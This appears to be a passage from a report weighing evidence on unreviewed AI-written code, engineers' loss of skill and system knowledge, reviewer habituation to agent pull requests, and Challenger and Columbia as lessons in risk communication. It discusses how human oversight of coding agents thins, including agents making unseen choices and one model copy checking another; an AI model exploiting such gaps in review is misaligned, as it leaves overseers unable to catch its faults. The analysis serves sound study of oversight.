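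Both findings could be true. The experiment tested a single task, while the Cursor study followed whole projects for months, long enough for extra code to accumulate. The experiment also provides little evidence about code that nobody reads, because its developers worked alongside an assistant and presumably looked at what they submitted. It gives some reason to think that AI-written code is maintainable when a person has shaped it. Neither study covers an agent that writes forty files overnight for an engineer who merges them unread.

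### Does the missing reader make the difference?

None of the studies discussed here ran the experiment that would measure the effect of review, which is to have people read some changes, merge similar ones unread, and compare the defects that follow.

Xia and Miller came closest to answering this question. For 177 of their projects, they calculated how quickly later commits changed agents' lines relative to people's lines in the same project, then looked for project features associated with a higher ratio. Each increase of 10 percentage points in the share of pull requests merged without review was associated with a ratio about 6% higher. The estimated ratio is 75% higher when no pull requests are reviewed than when all are, but the confidence interval runs from 1% to 204%.

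This is weaker support for review than it may look. The ratio counts every later edit, including routine ones, so it does not measure defects. If skipping review harmed people's code as much as agents' code, the ratio would not change. Projects that skip review may also differ in other ways, such as releasing rough work and revising it quickly. The model's six features together explained only 6% of the variation between projects. Xia and Miller also chose those features after screening candidates on the same data, which makes a borderline result more likely to be luck. They present weaker testing as part of the same pattern, but in their table, projects that changed test files more often had a higher ratio, not a lower one. That estimate could easily be chance too.

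*The Quiet Contributions* (2026) examined AI-generated pull requests that maintainers of popular Python projects accepted or rejected without comment. These changes substantially increased complexity and code-quality warnings but had a limited effect on security vulnerabilities. Accepted and rejected changes were similar on all three measures. The maintainers therefore do not seem to have selected for quality on these measures, though they may have had good reasons that no tool records, such as not wanting a feature. This is consistent with the link that McIntosh and colleagues found between undiscussed changes and later defects, though that link may not be causal.

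A large firm could run the missing experiment quite cheaply. It could randomly select some of the changes that now skip human review, have somebody read them, and compare later repairs with those in the unread group. About 2,500 changes in each group would be enough, by the usual statistical standards, to detect a drop in the share needing a repair from 3.7% to 2.3%, which is the gap between agents and people in open source. The firm with the doubling target averaged about 7,000 pull requests a month.

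### Reverts and repairs at the firm that reviewed less

That firm still offers the most relevant company data, because review coverage fell so far there. He and colleagues report that the share of pull requests that were reverts declined slightly over the whole period and did not rise when individual developers started using AI. We would expect more reverts if thinner review had let through many serious, obvious faults.

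The number of reverts rose even though their share of changes fell. He and colleagues estimate that, at the level of AI use reached in April 2026, the typical developer opened 1.8 times as many pull requests as before and 1.4 times as many reverts. At those rates, a team that used to merge 100 changes a month and revert two would now merge 180 and revert 2.8. Its share of reverts would fall from 2% to about 1.6%, but it would undo 40% more changes. Growing volume also makes the share look lower, because a revert comes after the change it undoes, so this month's reverts mostly relate to an earlier and smaller batch of code.

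Teams may also have begun to repair faulty changes rather than undo them, because an agent may be able to write a fix in minutes. Bug-fix pull requests per developer rose to 2.6 times their earlier level, faster than pull requests overall. This might mean that AI-written code needed more fixing, or that developers finally had time for old bugs. He and colleagues could not tell which, because they had no records from the firm's issue tracker. AI tools also write more consistent titles, which makes their bug fixes easier to recognise, but this doesn't seem to explain the whole increase.

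In a second test, He and colleagues checked for repairs soon after a merge. In the seven days after a pull request with the AI label was merged, its author was 5.3 percentage points more likely to open a bug fix in the same repository than after other pull requests. But the author was also 4.8 points more likely to open a new feature, which suggests that these authors were busier. After adjusting for this higher activity, the excess of bug fixes was 0.3 points after seven days and 0.6 after fourteen, both well within the range expected by chance.

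The test is too imprecise to rule out a problem. For 45.5% of pull requests, the author opened a bug fix in the same repository within a week, presumably for unrelated reasons in most cases, so a few extra repairs are hard to detect. Judging by the published p-value, the margin of error at seven days is about two percentage points either way. Takerngsaksiri and colleagues found an excess of verified fixes of 1.3 points over 30 days, so the firm could have had a problem of the same size without the test detecting it. The test also misses any repair that the author's colleagues made.

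It also does not isolate the effect of review. It compares labelled with unlabelled pull requests from the same month, and reviewers were equally likely to examine either kind. If reading less of the code let more defects through, repairs would have become more common after both kinds, so the comparison would not show the increase. Only the trend in reverts could show it, but better models, new tools and a different mix of work also affect that trend.

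Both measures would miss several kinds of damage. A latent defect such as the shop's double charge could easily go unrepaired for longer than two weeks. An incident such as an outage or a data leak may trace back to one change among thousands, so it barely affects an average even if it does more damage than all the other faults combined. Poor maintainability slows work months later, with nothing to revert. He et al. accept these limits and claim only that they found no sign of a sudden drop in quality.

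More pull requests also mean more repairs, even if quality per change stays the same. At the open-source rate for people's code, about 2.3 of every 100 pull requests would need a repair within 30 days. If those 100 grew to 310, in proportion to the firm's growth in volume, about seven would need a repair at the same rate, and about eleven at the rate for agents' code. These rates may not hold inside a company, but most of the increase in this example comes from volume, which a firm can measure without settling whether AI-written code is worse.

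Not all of that volume reaches users. Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), whose results MIT Sloan described in *AI boosts worker productivity*, found that AI raised coding activity by as much as 180% but releases by only 30%, with no matching rise in downloads. Some of the extra code may be rework or may be waiting for testing or approval, so customers may be exposed to fewer new defects than the growth in pull requests suggests. But a release can contain any number of changes, and if each one now contains twice as many, the 30% rise in releases would understate the increase in exposure. These figures don't measure the defect rate.

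### Surveys of failures

Industry surveys report much worse results than the repository studies. In July and August 2026, the debugging company Undo surveyed 300 senior engineering leaders at large American and British companies that build critical software on complex codebases. *AI code causes real world production outages* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) reports that 81% said their organisation had had a production incident or outage linked to its use of AI coding tools in the previous six months. More than nine in ten had seen serious defects, poorly optimised code or faults missed by tests reach production.

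Undo sells tools for finding such faults, and it chose companies where they are likely to be hard to find. The bigger problem is that a company counts as affected whether it had one such incident or fifty, and large companies have incidents often. Suppose a company has ten incidents in six months, AI writes half its code, and the AI-written code is half as likely to cause an incident as the rest. About one in three incidents would then involve AI-written code, and the chance that at least one of the ten did would be 98%. So the 81% figure is compatible with AI-written code being safer than code written by people. "Linked to" is also vague, and could cover an incident in which an engineer used an AI tool but some other fault caused the damage.

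Undo's other results are estimates by managers. The leaders said that their engineers spend 16.9 hours a week on debugging and 9.8 on producing code, and that 35% of AI-generated code reaches production before their teams fully understand it. Companies don't normally record how much code their staff understand, so the 35% figure is best read as a sign of worry among people who should know their teams. Leaders who have paid for AI tools have little reason to play down the benefit, yet 79% said release cycles were no faster than before AI.

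Logs of actual work don't rely on people's memory, but they often measure something other than defects. Farrag cites data on more than 10,000 developers in which merged pull requests rose by 98% and review time by 91%, while organisation-wide measures of delivery stayed flat. That supports the idea that review is a bottleneck, but it isn't direct evidence about defects. A 2024 report from Google's DORA research programme, which Farrag also cites, associated a 25% increase in AI adoption with a 7.2% fall in the stability of software delivery but a 3.4% rise in code quality. Those results predate the wide use of agents.

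Help Net Security's *Senior engineers are spending their week cleaning up AI-generated code* describes a study of American technology companies by New Relic, which sells software for monitoring systems in operation. Leaders rated AI-generated code above their own staff's at review, praising its clean structure and consistent style, yet production incidents had risen over the past year. Most teams said they often shipped such code without checking it line by line. A small experiment makes it somewhat more plausible that people overrate AI-generated code. *Does Co-Development with AI Assistants Lead to More Maintainable Code?* cites a study of 47 people by Perry and colleagues, in which participants with an AI assistant of a much earlier generation wrote less secure code but were more likely to believe it was secure.

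Help Net Security doesn't give the number of people surveyed or the wording of the questions, and nearly all the leaders endorsed the kind of monitoring that New Relic sells. The article reports that AI-generated code introduces close to twice as many critical problems in operation as "peer-reviewed human-authored code". This compares code that teams often ship unchecked with code that a colleague has reviewed, so even if the figure is accurate, a manager could not tell from it whether to replace the coding tool or have more people read what it writes.

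## How do engineers lose the ability to judge code?

More reviewers help only if they can judge the code. To catch the double charge in the shop's checkout, an engineer needs general skill, such as knowing that a time-out doesn't prove a payment failed, and knowledge of the particular system, such as whether this payment provider discards duplicate requests. When that engineer leaves, somebody else must be able to take over, so the shop also depends on a supply of future experts.

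An organisation can lose its engineers' skill, their knowledge of its systems, or its supply of new experts while keeping the other two. A skilled engineer in her first week doesn't yet know the system. A company whose staff are skilled and know its code well can still be training nobody to replace them. The losses also happen at different speeds. Skill probably fades over years, knowledge of a system can disappear when one person resigns, and a shortage of new experts may take a decade to show.

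### An argument from control rooms

In *Ironies of Automation*, Bainbridge (1983) argued that all three losses affect operators of industrial plants once computers do the routine work. Designers automate the tasks they know how to automate and leave the rest to the operator, who has to watch the automatic system and take over when it fails. By then something has usually gone wrong, so the operator needs more skill than normal. But skills fade without use, and automation has taken away the routine work that maintained them.

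Bainbridge thought operators lose skill at diagnosis as much as at manual control when they stop practicing. People easily recall only what they use often, and they learn how a process behaves by acting on it and seeing the result. She doubted that classroom teaching could replace this experience. Operators also needed to know the plant's current state. Manual operators sometimes arrived 15 to 30 minutes before a shift to get a feel for it, but someone who suddenly takes over from a computer has no time to do so. She also reported a concern that automated plants were "riding on" the skills of former manual operators, which later generations could not be expected to have.

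Asking people to watch more carefully doesn't solve the problem. Bainbridge cited experiments showing that even motivated people cannot watch for rare events for longer than about half an hour. Some plants made operators keep a log to hold their attention, but people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. Reviewers can likewise approve pull requests without noticing what is in the code.

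Bainbridge's argument only partly applies to software. She drew on other people's studies of industrial plants and cockpits, where an operator may have only minutes or seconds to act. A code reviewer can take an afternoon, run the program and ask an AI model to explain the code. Her argument fits best during an outage, when an engineer has to quickly repair code that nobody on the team wrote.

### Learning with an assistant

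In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) tested whether programmers learn a new skill when AI helps them. They recruited 52 people who programmed in Python at least once a week and had never used Trio, a library for running several operations at the same time. They randomly assigned half to work with a chat assistant based on OpenAI's GPT-4o, which could write complete solutions on request. All participants had instructions, web search and up to 35 minutes for two short tasks. Participants then took a quiz without AI on finding errors, reading code and explaining the library's main ideas.

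People who had used AI scored 4.15 points lower out of 27, and the gap was largest on finding errors. The paper describes the overall gap as 17%, and Anthropic, where Tamkin works, gives averages of 50% for the AI group and 67% for the other group in its summary. But 4.15 points out of 27 is closer to 15 percentage points. Because the study had so few participants, the published statistics are compatible with a true gap of about one to seven points on the 27-point scale.

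Participants with AI were not significantly faster, averaging about 23 minutes against 25 for those without it. Some spent a long time writing questions to the assistant. The AI group also ran into fewer errors, with a median of one against three. Shen and Tamkin think people learn to debug partly by fixing errors on their own, which would explain why the gap between the groups was widest in debugging.

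They watched recordings of the sessions and sorted most of the people with AI into six groups by how they had used it.

| How people used the assistant | People | Average quiz score | Average minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write all the code | 4 | 39% | 19.5 |
| Asked questions at first, then had it write the code | 4 | 35% | 22 |
| Repeatedly had it find or check for errors | 4 | 24% | 31 |
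| Had it write code, then asked questions to understand it | 2 | 86% | 24 |
| Asked for code and explanations together | 3 | 68% | 24 |
| Asked only about concepts and wrote the code themselves | 7 | 65% | 22 |

The twelve people in the last three groups averaged about 69%, slightly above the roughly 65% of those who worked without AI. The other twelve averaged about 33%. Participants chose how to use AI, so these scores don't show that it is harmless to people who ask it for explanations. Stronger or more curious programmers may have asked better questions and would have scored well anyway. The experiment randomly assigned access to AI, so it is much better evidence for the overall gap than for advice on how to use the tool.

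The evidence for the overall gap has weaknesses too. Six people in the group without AI got full marks on a short test of related knowledge before the experiment, compared with three in the other group, which could explain a little of the difference. The participants were crowd workers with no reason to remember Trio the next day. As one critic quoted by InfoQ (2026) pointed out, the study measured how people learn something new, not what happens to skills they already have. So it can't show that an engineer with ten years' experience gets worse at reading code by using an agent.

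Still, experienced engineers also have to learn new things. Over half of the participants had at least seven years' experience, and those who worked without AI scored higher on average at every level of experience. Shen and Tamkin expect a bigger effect from coding agents, which require less effort from the user than a chat assistant does. That is a reasonable guess, but they didn't test agents.

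People may also not notice how little they have learned. In *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026), people solved logic puzzles, some with AI help, and then solved more without it. Those who had asked for help later solved 3.42 items a minute correctly, compared with 3.86 for those who had not. Weaker solvers may have been more likely to ask for help, so the help may not have caused the difference. But people's results with AI consistently overstated what they could do alone afterwards. A manager who judged engineers by their output with an agent could likewise overestimate what they can do without it.

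### Knowing your own system

Even a highly skilled engineer has to learn how a particular program works, and people used to learn much of this by writing it. *Your Programming Students' Cognition with ChatGPT* (2026) asked 55 people to recall a line of code they had just submitted. Of the 26 who had worked without AI, 85% recalled one accurately, compared with 48% of the 29 who had used it. Two days later, twelve of the AI users (41%) could recall nothing, compared with one person who had worked without AI.

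People can remember a line of code without understanding the program, and they probably remember what they typed better than what they pasted anyway. The gap in accurate recall also narrowed over the two days, to 65% without AI against 45% with it, because people who had worked without AI forgot more. *(Im)Paired Programming* (2026) used questions closer to what a reviewer has to answer. Participants built a small game, then had to explain what pieces of the code were for and predict how the game would behave if the code changed. Coding agents made them more productive but harmed their understanding.

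These experiments concern the person who submits the code, whom reviewers have long relied on to explain it. If the submitter doesn't know how a change works and a colleague approves it unread, the team has a working feature that nobody understands.

A rough calculation shows how much a second reader can matter. Suppose a fifth of a company's engineers leave each year, independently of one another. If only the author understands a piece of code, there is about a 49% chance that nobody who understood it will still be there after three years. If a reviewer understood it too, the chance falls to about 24%. If neither the author nor the reviewer understood it, nobody did from the start. People also forget, and notes or a patient colleague can restore lost knowledge, so these figures show only how the risk changes with the number of people who know the code.

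Much of this knowledge used to spread without anybody planning it. The software engineer Addy Osmani writes in *Agentic Code Review* (Osmani, 2026) that review worked by a "happy accident". A senior engineer could read code faster than a junior could write it, so reviewers kept up, and everyone learned how the system fitted together by reading one another's changes. When agents write code faster than anybody can read it, a company has to set aside time for the learning that used to happen during review.

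Agents also leave reviewers with less to learn from. Osmani says an agent may weigh several options before writing a change, but the team usually discards that reasoning once the code is ready. He thinks much of the problem would go away if the agent attached a record of what it had tried to do and what it had ruled out. Such a record would help reviewers understand the code, but it might not explain why the business wanted the change.

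### Do reviewers become less careful?

An engineer with the skill and knowledge to find a fault can still miss it by not looking. Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *Habituation at the Gate*, followed 400 people who had each reviewed at least ten agent pull requests in popular open-source projects. The share of reviews that were approvals rose from 30.1% in the earlier half of each person's reviews to 36.8% in the later half. Between the first and last tenths, that share rose from 27.9% to 42.4%, and comments on specific lines fell from 1.01 per review to 0.79.

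Yu and colleagues favor habituation as the explanation, meaning that people inspect code less carefully after many uneventful reviews. About 52% of the reviewers became more approving, but 28% became less so and the rest stayed the same. The typical wait for a review grew from 3.9 to 13.5 hours. Yu and colleagues attribute this to a growing queue, though they have no record of how long reviewers spent reading.

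Reviewers may instead have approved more because the agents improved and their code had fewer faults. All four of the main agents received updates during the study. Yu and colleagues tried to rule this explanation out. They found that the pull requests did not get smaller, and that reviewers who dealt with several agents became more approving of three of them by similar amounts. Approval of people's code in the same projects fell over the same months, so reviewers weren't becoming more lenient about everything.

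None of these checks rules out the possibility that several agents improved at once, which would produce much the same results. Yu and colleagues rely most on the fall in comments, arguing that people with good reason to trust the agents would approve more but inspect just as closely. But reviewers who inspect just as closely would also comment less on better code, because they would find fewer faults to write about. The attempt to separate the effects of experience and time statistically is also fragile, because each reviewer gains experience as time passes.

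Yu and colleagues acknowledge that they had no direct measure of the quality of the agents' code. They leave open whether the changes a reviewer approved later contained more faults than those approved earlier. The extra approvals were a mistake if the later changes had more faults. Otherwise, reviewers may have saved time sensibly, although they would still have learned less about the code they skimmed.

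### The loop that practitioners fear

The theory that shallow review makes reviewers worse comes from what software developers have written about their own work. Agarwal and colleagues collected 38,709 blog posts and forum threads, then sampled 3,100 of the relevant ones written in 2025 and 2026. Three AI annotators labelled each passage, one looking for ways AI weakens review, another for ways it strengthens review, and a third with no set slant. The researchers then built the theory largely by hand, with 26 factors, such as review load and reviewers' skill, and 67 claims about how they affect one another.

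Its main loop is easier to follow in the online shop. Suppose that the engineer who handled the refunds now gets thirty pull requests a week instead of ten. With less time for each, she skims the change that retries payments and approves it. Because she skimmed it, she doesn't learn that the checkout now repeats payment requests, and this adds to the shop's comprehension debt. (The software researcher Margaret-Anne Storey calls a similar loss of shared understanding "cognitive debt".)

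A month later, an agent proposes sending payments to a second provider whenever the first is slow. The engineer doesn't know that the checkout retries payments, so she doesn't ask whether both providers might charge the same card. Even if she has time to read the change carefully, she is now less able to judge it. Code she doesn't understand also takes longer to read, so her review queue grows and she skims more.

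The theory describes other changes that speed this up. Developers who spend their days reviewing write less code, and many practitioners believe that people learn to review by writing. When a team hands review over to AI, it loses some of the conversations in which senior engineers taught junior ones. The theory also predicts that even attentive reviewers will come to understand the code less if they concentrate on the purpose and overall design of changes and leave the individual lines to a machine.

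The loop can also run the other way. A sceptical reviewer reads more closely, learns more about the code and so finds faults more easily next time. Agarwal and colleagues therefore think the effect of agents on review depends on how experienced the reviewers are and how a team organises its work.

The theory is based on what practitioners believe, and nobody has tested it as a whole. Some of the posts may be AI-written, and software vendors wrote others to sell a product. But parts of the theory have outside support. At the firm with the doubling target, silent approvals per reviewer roughly doubled as volume grew. The student experiments suggest that people understand less of the code they didn't write, and programmers Bacchelli and Bird surveyed at Microsoft said that reviewers who knew the files gave deeper feedback.

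No study here has followed a team long enough to show whether a year of skimming makes its reviews worse. The loop is plausible but could turn out to be slow or weak. Outages might interrupt it by forcing people to study the code, and an AI model might explain unfamiliar code well enough for a reviewer to catch up when it matters.

### What staff at AI laboratories say

AI companies have used coding agents more intensively than almost anyone else, and some of their staff say they no longer follow the code. Bodkin and colleagues collected several such statements. Daniel Selsam of OpenAI wrote that he barely looks at raw code, and warned more broadly that "human researchers are losing the ability and the will to take true ownership" of research that AI models drive. The OpenAI researcher who posts on X as roon wrote that people had no real choice but to have a second copy of the company's Astra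 model read what the first had produced.

An unnamed Anthropic employee, quoted in the company's report on AI that helps build its successors, described days when everything breaks for reasons they don't understand and "I realize I have no idea what I've been up to anymore". Bainbridge described the same situation, in which a person must suddenly take over a process they haven't been following. The quote suggests that the employee lost knowledge of a particular system, though they may be as skilled as ever.

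Selsam also mentions will, which the experiments don't measure. Bainbridge knew of one automated plant where managers had to be present at night to stop the operators switching it back to manual control. Those operators seem to have wanted to keep doing the work. But engineers who find agents faster and more pleasant to use may have little desire to keep practising by hand, even if their employer allows it.

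OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, gave a more mixed account to *MIT Technology Review*. According to The Decoder, a year earlier he had typed all his code himself, without autocomplete, and called himself "very pedantic" about it. AI now finishes experiments over a weekend that would once have taken him a week to code, but he would not let it design a whole complex system. His judgement about where to draw that line presumably comes partly from his years of writing code.

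These statements describe how some people work and how they feel about it, but they don't show that anyone has become worse at finding faults. People who are worried or impressed are also more likely to speak up. OpenAI says its researchers now use coding agents throughout the day, often several at once, so the habits these employees describe are probably not unusual there. The employees also have reason to be careful with their words, since each is describing a weakness in work that their company sells or depends on.

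### Who will replace the experts?

Most of today's senior engineers learned to code before coding agents existed. If Shen and Tamkin are right about learning, a company could rely on these engineers to review its code well for years while failing to train enough people to replace them. The company would not see this problem in measures of its current performance.

Companies can also shrink the supply of engineers who can judge code by hiring fewer beginners. Hiring of junior developers weakened after 2022, but people dispute how much of the decline AI caused. Interest rates rose steeply at about the same time, and technology companies were cutting back after hiring heavily during the pandemic. Early AI assistants were also far less capable than today's agents, so they are less likely to have replaced many junior engineers at the start of the decline. They could still have discouraged hiring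 if managers expected them to improve.

If high interest rates explain most of the decline in junior hiring, it should recover when rates fall, but it may not recover at all if managers believe that agents can do a junior engineer's work. While the decline lasts, either cause reduces the future supply of experts equally. If it takes eight years to train somebody to review a payment system without supervision, a company that hires no juniors in 2026 will lack those reviewers in 2034.

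Companies have a weak incentive to prevent this, because engineers they train can leave for other firms. When juniors did useful routine work, training partly paid for itself. Agents now do much of that work, so a firm under cost pressure may prefer to hire experienced people trained elsewhere. This can work only while enough other firms still train juniors.

The people who do enter the field may also learn differently. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026) studied users of Codeforces, a programming contest site, and found that newer users practised in a different style from earlier ones, in a way consistent with AI help, while established users had not changed their style in the same way. The study doesn't show that AI caused the difference, and solving contest puzzles is different from maintaining a payment system.

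There is less evidence about beginners than the public debate suggests. Only four of the 52 participants in Shen and Tamkin's experiment had three years' experience or less, though people often cite it as a warning about junior staff. Using an AI assistant might harm beginners more because they have less knowledge to fall back on, but it might also help them more because they can ask it questions they would be embarrassed to ask a colleague.

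### Do engineers simply move up a level?

Optimists reply that engineers have lost skills before without much harm. Early programmers wrote assembly language, which spells out individual instructions for the machine. Compilers then took over this work by translating more readable languages into those instructions. Most programmers stopped reading machine instructions and worked on larger problems, while a few specialists kept the skill. Optimists see agents as the next step and expect engineers to judge designs and goals instead of lines of code.

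Osmani broadly agrees. He thinks humans can no longer realistically read every line, and that their job is now to decide whether a change is worth making, check the most dangerous code, and take responsibility for the result. One of his examples is Kun Chen, a former senior engineer at Meta who builds software alone and merges about 40 pull requests a day, mostly without reading them. Chen writes detailed plans before the agents start, and an automated check examines the code before it merges. He understands what each change is for, even if he doesn't know how every line works.

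Some skills do stop mattering, as people who compare agents to compilers point out. Shen and Tamkin left code writing out of their quiz, partly because people can now easily look up exact syntax. An engineer who forgets the order of a function's arguments has lost very little. If agents become reliable enough at turning a precise design into code, knowing how to write that code may matter about as little as knowing assembly does now.

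But a compiler starts from a complete description of what the program should do. The programmer has already decided in the source code whether to repeat a payment request, and the compiler has to preserve that decision. An instruction to "retry when a payment times out" doesn't specify what should happen if the first charge went through. The agent has to decide, and a person who reads only the instruction will not see what it chose. Practitioners in Agarwal and colleagues' sample also complain that agents give different results from one run to the next, while a compiler with the same settings normally produces a program that behaves the same way each time.

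Compilers and agents also differ in what a team keeps afterwards. Programmers who use a compiler keep the source code, edit it when they need something new, and recompile it. A team that uses agents usually keeps the generated code and builds on it for years, and may discard the request that produced it. A person or another agent therefore has to understand the generated code to change the system safely. Chen's detailed plans reduce this difference, since a sufficiently complete plan starts to function as source code, but writing such plans takes much of the skill that people fear losing.

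It is harder to say where high-level judgement comes from. Chen and Pachocki both developed theirs by writing code, and one practitioner in the sample asked, "How can you review what you do not yet know how to build?" Yet many programmers became good without ever writing assembly, because they could quickly see whether their programs in other languages worked and learn from the result.

Design decisions usually give much slower feedback. A poor way of dividing a payment system into parts may cause trouble only after two years, when someone tries to add a new currency. If Bainbridge was right that people learn through use and feedback, engineers who only make high-level decisions may learn slowly and from few examples. Agents might change that by letting a beginner build the same system three ways in a week and see which is easiest to extend. No experiment described here has tested this.

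The case for moving up a level is therefore strongest for people like Chen, who already know how to build software and have no team that needs to share the knowledge. It is much weaker for a company that maintains an old system with many users, particularly if it expects new staff to supervise agents without having done the work themselves. Engineers at such a company who sense that something is wrong may also struggle to explain the danger to the people who control the budget.

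## Why do technical warnings fail to move the managers who set budgets?

An engineer who asks for more human review wants a manager to pay a known cost now to avoid an uncertain loss later. Even a manager who trusts the engineer may not be able to tell whether the extra review is worth the money.

A hypothetical company that merges 10,000 changes a year and pays $100 for a person to review each one would save $1 million a year by skipping review. If each failure that review would have prevented costs $5 million, the company comes out ahead as long as there is fewer than one such failure every five years, or one per 50,000 changes.

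| Chance that an unread change causes such a failure | Average result of the cut, per year | Share of years with no failure |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100,000 | Gains $500,000 | 90% |
| 1 in 50,000 | Breaks even | 82% |
| 1 in 20,000 | Loses $1.5 million | 61% |
| 1 in 10,000 | Loses $4 million | 37% |

Whether to cut human review depends on a probability that the manager cannot check. The cut is sensible if the probability is 1 in 100,000 and a bad mistake if it is 1 in 10,000, but nobody can tell which it is by looking at the code.

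Experience doesn't help much either. Suppose the manager at first thinks failure rates of 1 in 100,000 and 1 in 10,000 changes are equally likely. A year without a failure should raise the manager's confidence in the lower rate from 50% to about 71%. To be 95% confident that the cut at least breaks even, the company would need about 15 years without a failure, and by then it would have replaced its tools and most of its engineers. The sampling experiment that could measure everyday repairs is far too small to measure a failure that happens once in 50,000 changes.

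The manager may also have left before the loss occurs, whereas the savings from cutting review appear in the accounts straight away. At a failure rate of 1 in 20,000, the company should expect one failure every two years, but a manager who changes jobs two years after cutting review has a 37% chance of leaving before one happens.

The example is simpler than real life, mostly in ways that make cutting review look better than it would be in practice. It ignores what reviewers learn about the system. It also assumes that failures show up at once, but a defect such as the shop's double charge may sit in the code for more than a year, so a year without incidents is even weaker evidence that the cut was safe. But real reviewers would miss some of these faults, and automated checks might catch some of them more cheaply.

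An engineer who says that cutting review is dangerous may well be right, but the manager can't tell from the warning which row of the table the company is in. NASA's managers had a similar problem before both Space Shuttle disasters, and the official investigations recorded what the managers heard and how they responded.

### Challenger

On 28 January 1986, the Space Shuttle Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after launch, killing all seven people on board. Hot gas had escaped through a joint in one of its two solid-fuel boosters, which the contractor Morton Thiokol had built. Rubber O-rings were supposed to seal the boosters' joints.

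According to the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident, NASA had listed the booster's O-ring seals since 1982 as a part with no backup, whose failure could destroy the vehicle. After a primary O-ring failed on one flight, NASA placed a formal constraint on further launches in July 1985. Lawrence Mulloy, who managed the boosters at NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center, waived the constraint for six launches in a row. The senior officials in charge of the Challenger launch did not know about the constraint or the waivers.

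The evening before the launch, forecasters expected about 26°F (−3°C) at lift-off. Thiokol's engineers feared that cold, stiff rubber would seal too slowly. On the earlier flight with the coldest O-rings, at 53°F, more hot gas had got past the seals than on any other. In a telephone conference with NASA, Thiokol's vice president of engineering, Robert Lund, recommended against launching with the O-rings below 53°F.

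NASA's objections had some basis. Gas had also got past a seal on a flight at 75°F, so the link with temperature wasn't clear. Roger Boisjoly, a Thiokol engineer who worked on the seals, replied that the damage on the cold flight looked much worse. When asked to quantify his concern, he said he couldn't, though he and a colleague had been trying since October to get data on the rubber's resilience. Mulloy complained that Thiokol was proposing a new launch rule on the eve of a launch, after 24 successful flights without one, and that the rule might ground the Shuttle until April. George Hardy, Marshall's deputy director of science and engineering, said he was appalled by the recommendation but that he would not launch against the contractor's advice.

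Thiokol's staff then asked for five minutes to talk privately and took about thirty. Boisjoly and his colleague Arnold Thompson argued their case again with a sketch and photographs, and stopped when they saw that they weren't persuading the managers. Jerald Mason, a senior vice president, told Lund to "take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat". Four managers, including Lund, then reversed the recommendation. Nobody spoke up when a NASA manager asked whether anyone on the call disagreed.

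Lund later told the Commission that the burden of proof had shifted. Thiokol had always had to convince NASA that it was ready to fly, but that evening its staff found themselves trying to prove that the motor would fail, and they could not. The physicist Richard Feynman, a member of the Commission, pointed out to Boisjoly that such a proof was impossible. Five of the joints held even on the flight that destroyed Challenger, so a "proof" that the seals would fail in the cold would have been wrong about most of them.

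If NASA had instead asked for proof that the launch was safe, Thiokol could not have provided that either. As far as Mulloy knew, nobody had tested the complete seal below 40°F. Allan McDonald, Thiokol's senior representative at the launch site, made roughly this argument to NASA officials while his colleagues were conferring. He could see why NASA disputed the 53-degree limit, but not how it could accept a launch below 40. His argument was probably stronger than the one Thiokol had presented, because it didn't depend on a disputed pattern in past flights.

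A company can set the same trap for its own engineers. If a manager asks them to prove that merging a set of changes unread will cause an outage, they will nearly always fail, because most unread changes do no harm. If the manager asks instead for evidence that this kind of change is safe to merge unread, the same lack of data becomes a reason to keep the review. But a company that always put the burden of proof on those who want to skip review would never drop any, because nobody can prove that a change is safe either.

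### Why managers and engineers disagreed a thousandfold

In *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle*, an appendix to the Commission's report, Feynman found that estimates of the chance of losing a Shuttle ranged from roughly 1 in 100 to 1 in 100,000, with the higher figures coming from working engineers and the lower ones from management. At 1 in 100,000, he noted, NASA could launch a Shuttle every day for 300 years and expect to lose only one. NASA eventually lost two Shuttles in 135 flights, a rate much closer to the engineers' estimate.

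But the engineers disagreed among themselves. For the Shuttle's main engines, Marshall's engineers put the risk of failure at 1 in 300, and engineers at the manufacturer, Rocketdyne, put it at 1 in 10,000. An independent consultant thought 1 or 2 in 100 was reasonable. A manager who asked all three would have heard estimates that differed by a factor of at least 100. In the invented company, a tenfold error is enough to turn a gain of $500,000 a year into a loss of $4 million.

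The Shuttle's flight record could not settle how risky each flight was. If the risk was 1 in 100 per flight, there was a 79% chance that the first 24 flights would all return safely. Feynman compared relying on such a record to Russian roulette, where surviving the first shot is little comfort for the next.

Feynman thought the O-rings offered better evidence, because their designers had not meant them to erode at all. Before one launch, officials noted that erosion had reached only a third of the depth at which a ring had failed in a test, and they called this a safety factor of three. Feynman argued that if a crack appears a third of the way through a beam of a new bridge, the design has failed, even if the bridge is still standing. Nobody understood why the erosion varied from flight to flight, so nobody could rule out erosion three times as deep on the next one.

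Each flight that returned safely with an eroded seal made the next one easier to approve, a process Diane Vaughan called the normalisation of deviance. In *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), she argued that engineers and managers had come to accept the erosion together, mostly while following the rules. She rejected the popular view that managers knowingly gambled with lives to keep to a schedule. Boisjoly's testimony partly supports her argument. He told the Commission that some test results had made him comfortable with continuing to fly in normal conditions, and he objected when the cold took the seals outside the range he and his colleagues were used to.

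Code review gives software teams a record of near misses, such as a double-charge bug caught before the merge. A manager who counted these catches would learn something about the risk without waiting for a disaster. When a company stops reviewing a class of changes, it also stops collecting this evidence, and the manager cannot tell whether those changes contain latent defects.

Feynman found a similar problem in the Shuttle's flight software, although he considered its checking excellent. An independent group tested each release as a customer would, and had found unexpected errors only about six times. Managers had recently suggested cutting these expensive tests as unnecessary so late in the programme. One of those errors might have killed a crew, and developers may work more carefully when they know that somebody will check, although six errors over several years may look like a poor return.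 Feynman advised saving money by requesting fewer changes, while still testing each one just as thoroughly. A company with coding agents could do the same, though it would have to give up some of the output it bought them for.

He offered two explanations for management's figure. Managers may have exaggerated the Shuttle's safety to keep government money coming, or they may have sincerely believed the figure, which would mean they hardly communicated with their engineers. Better explanations from engineers would have changed nothing if managers were exaggerating, but might have changed a lot if they believed the figure.

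### Columbia

Columbia is a better example of failed communication. On 16 January 2003, about 80 seconds after launch, insulating foam broke off the external fuel tank and hit the Shuttle's left wing. On 1 February, hot gas entered the damaged wing during re-entry, destroyed the Shuttle and killed its crew of seven. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Report Volume I* (2003) reconstructed what happened in the 16 days between.

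The tank was designed not to shed debris, yet debris had struck the Shuttle on every flight. Over 113 missions, NASA staff had come to see foam strikes mainly as damage to repair between flights. The Board called this normalisation of deviance and found striking parallels with Challenger.
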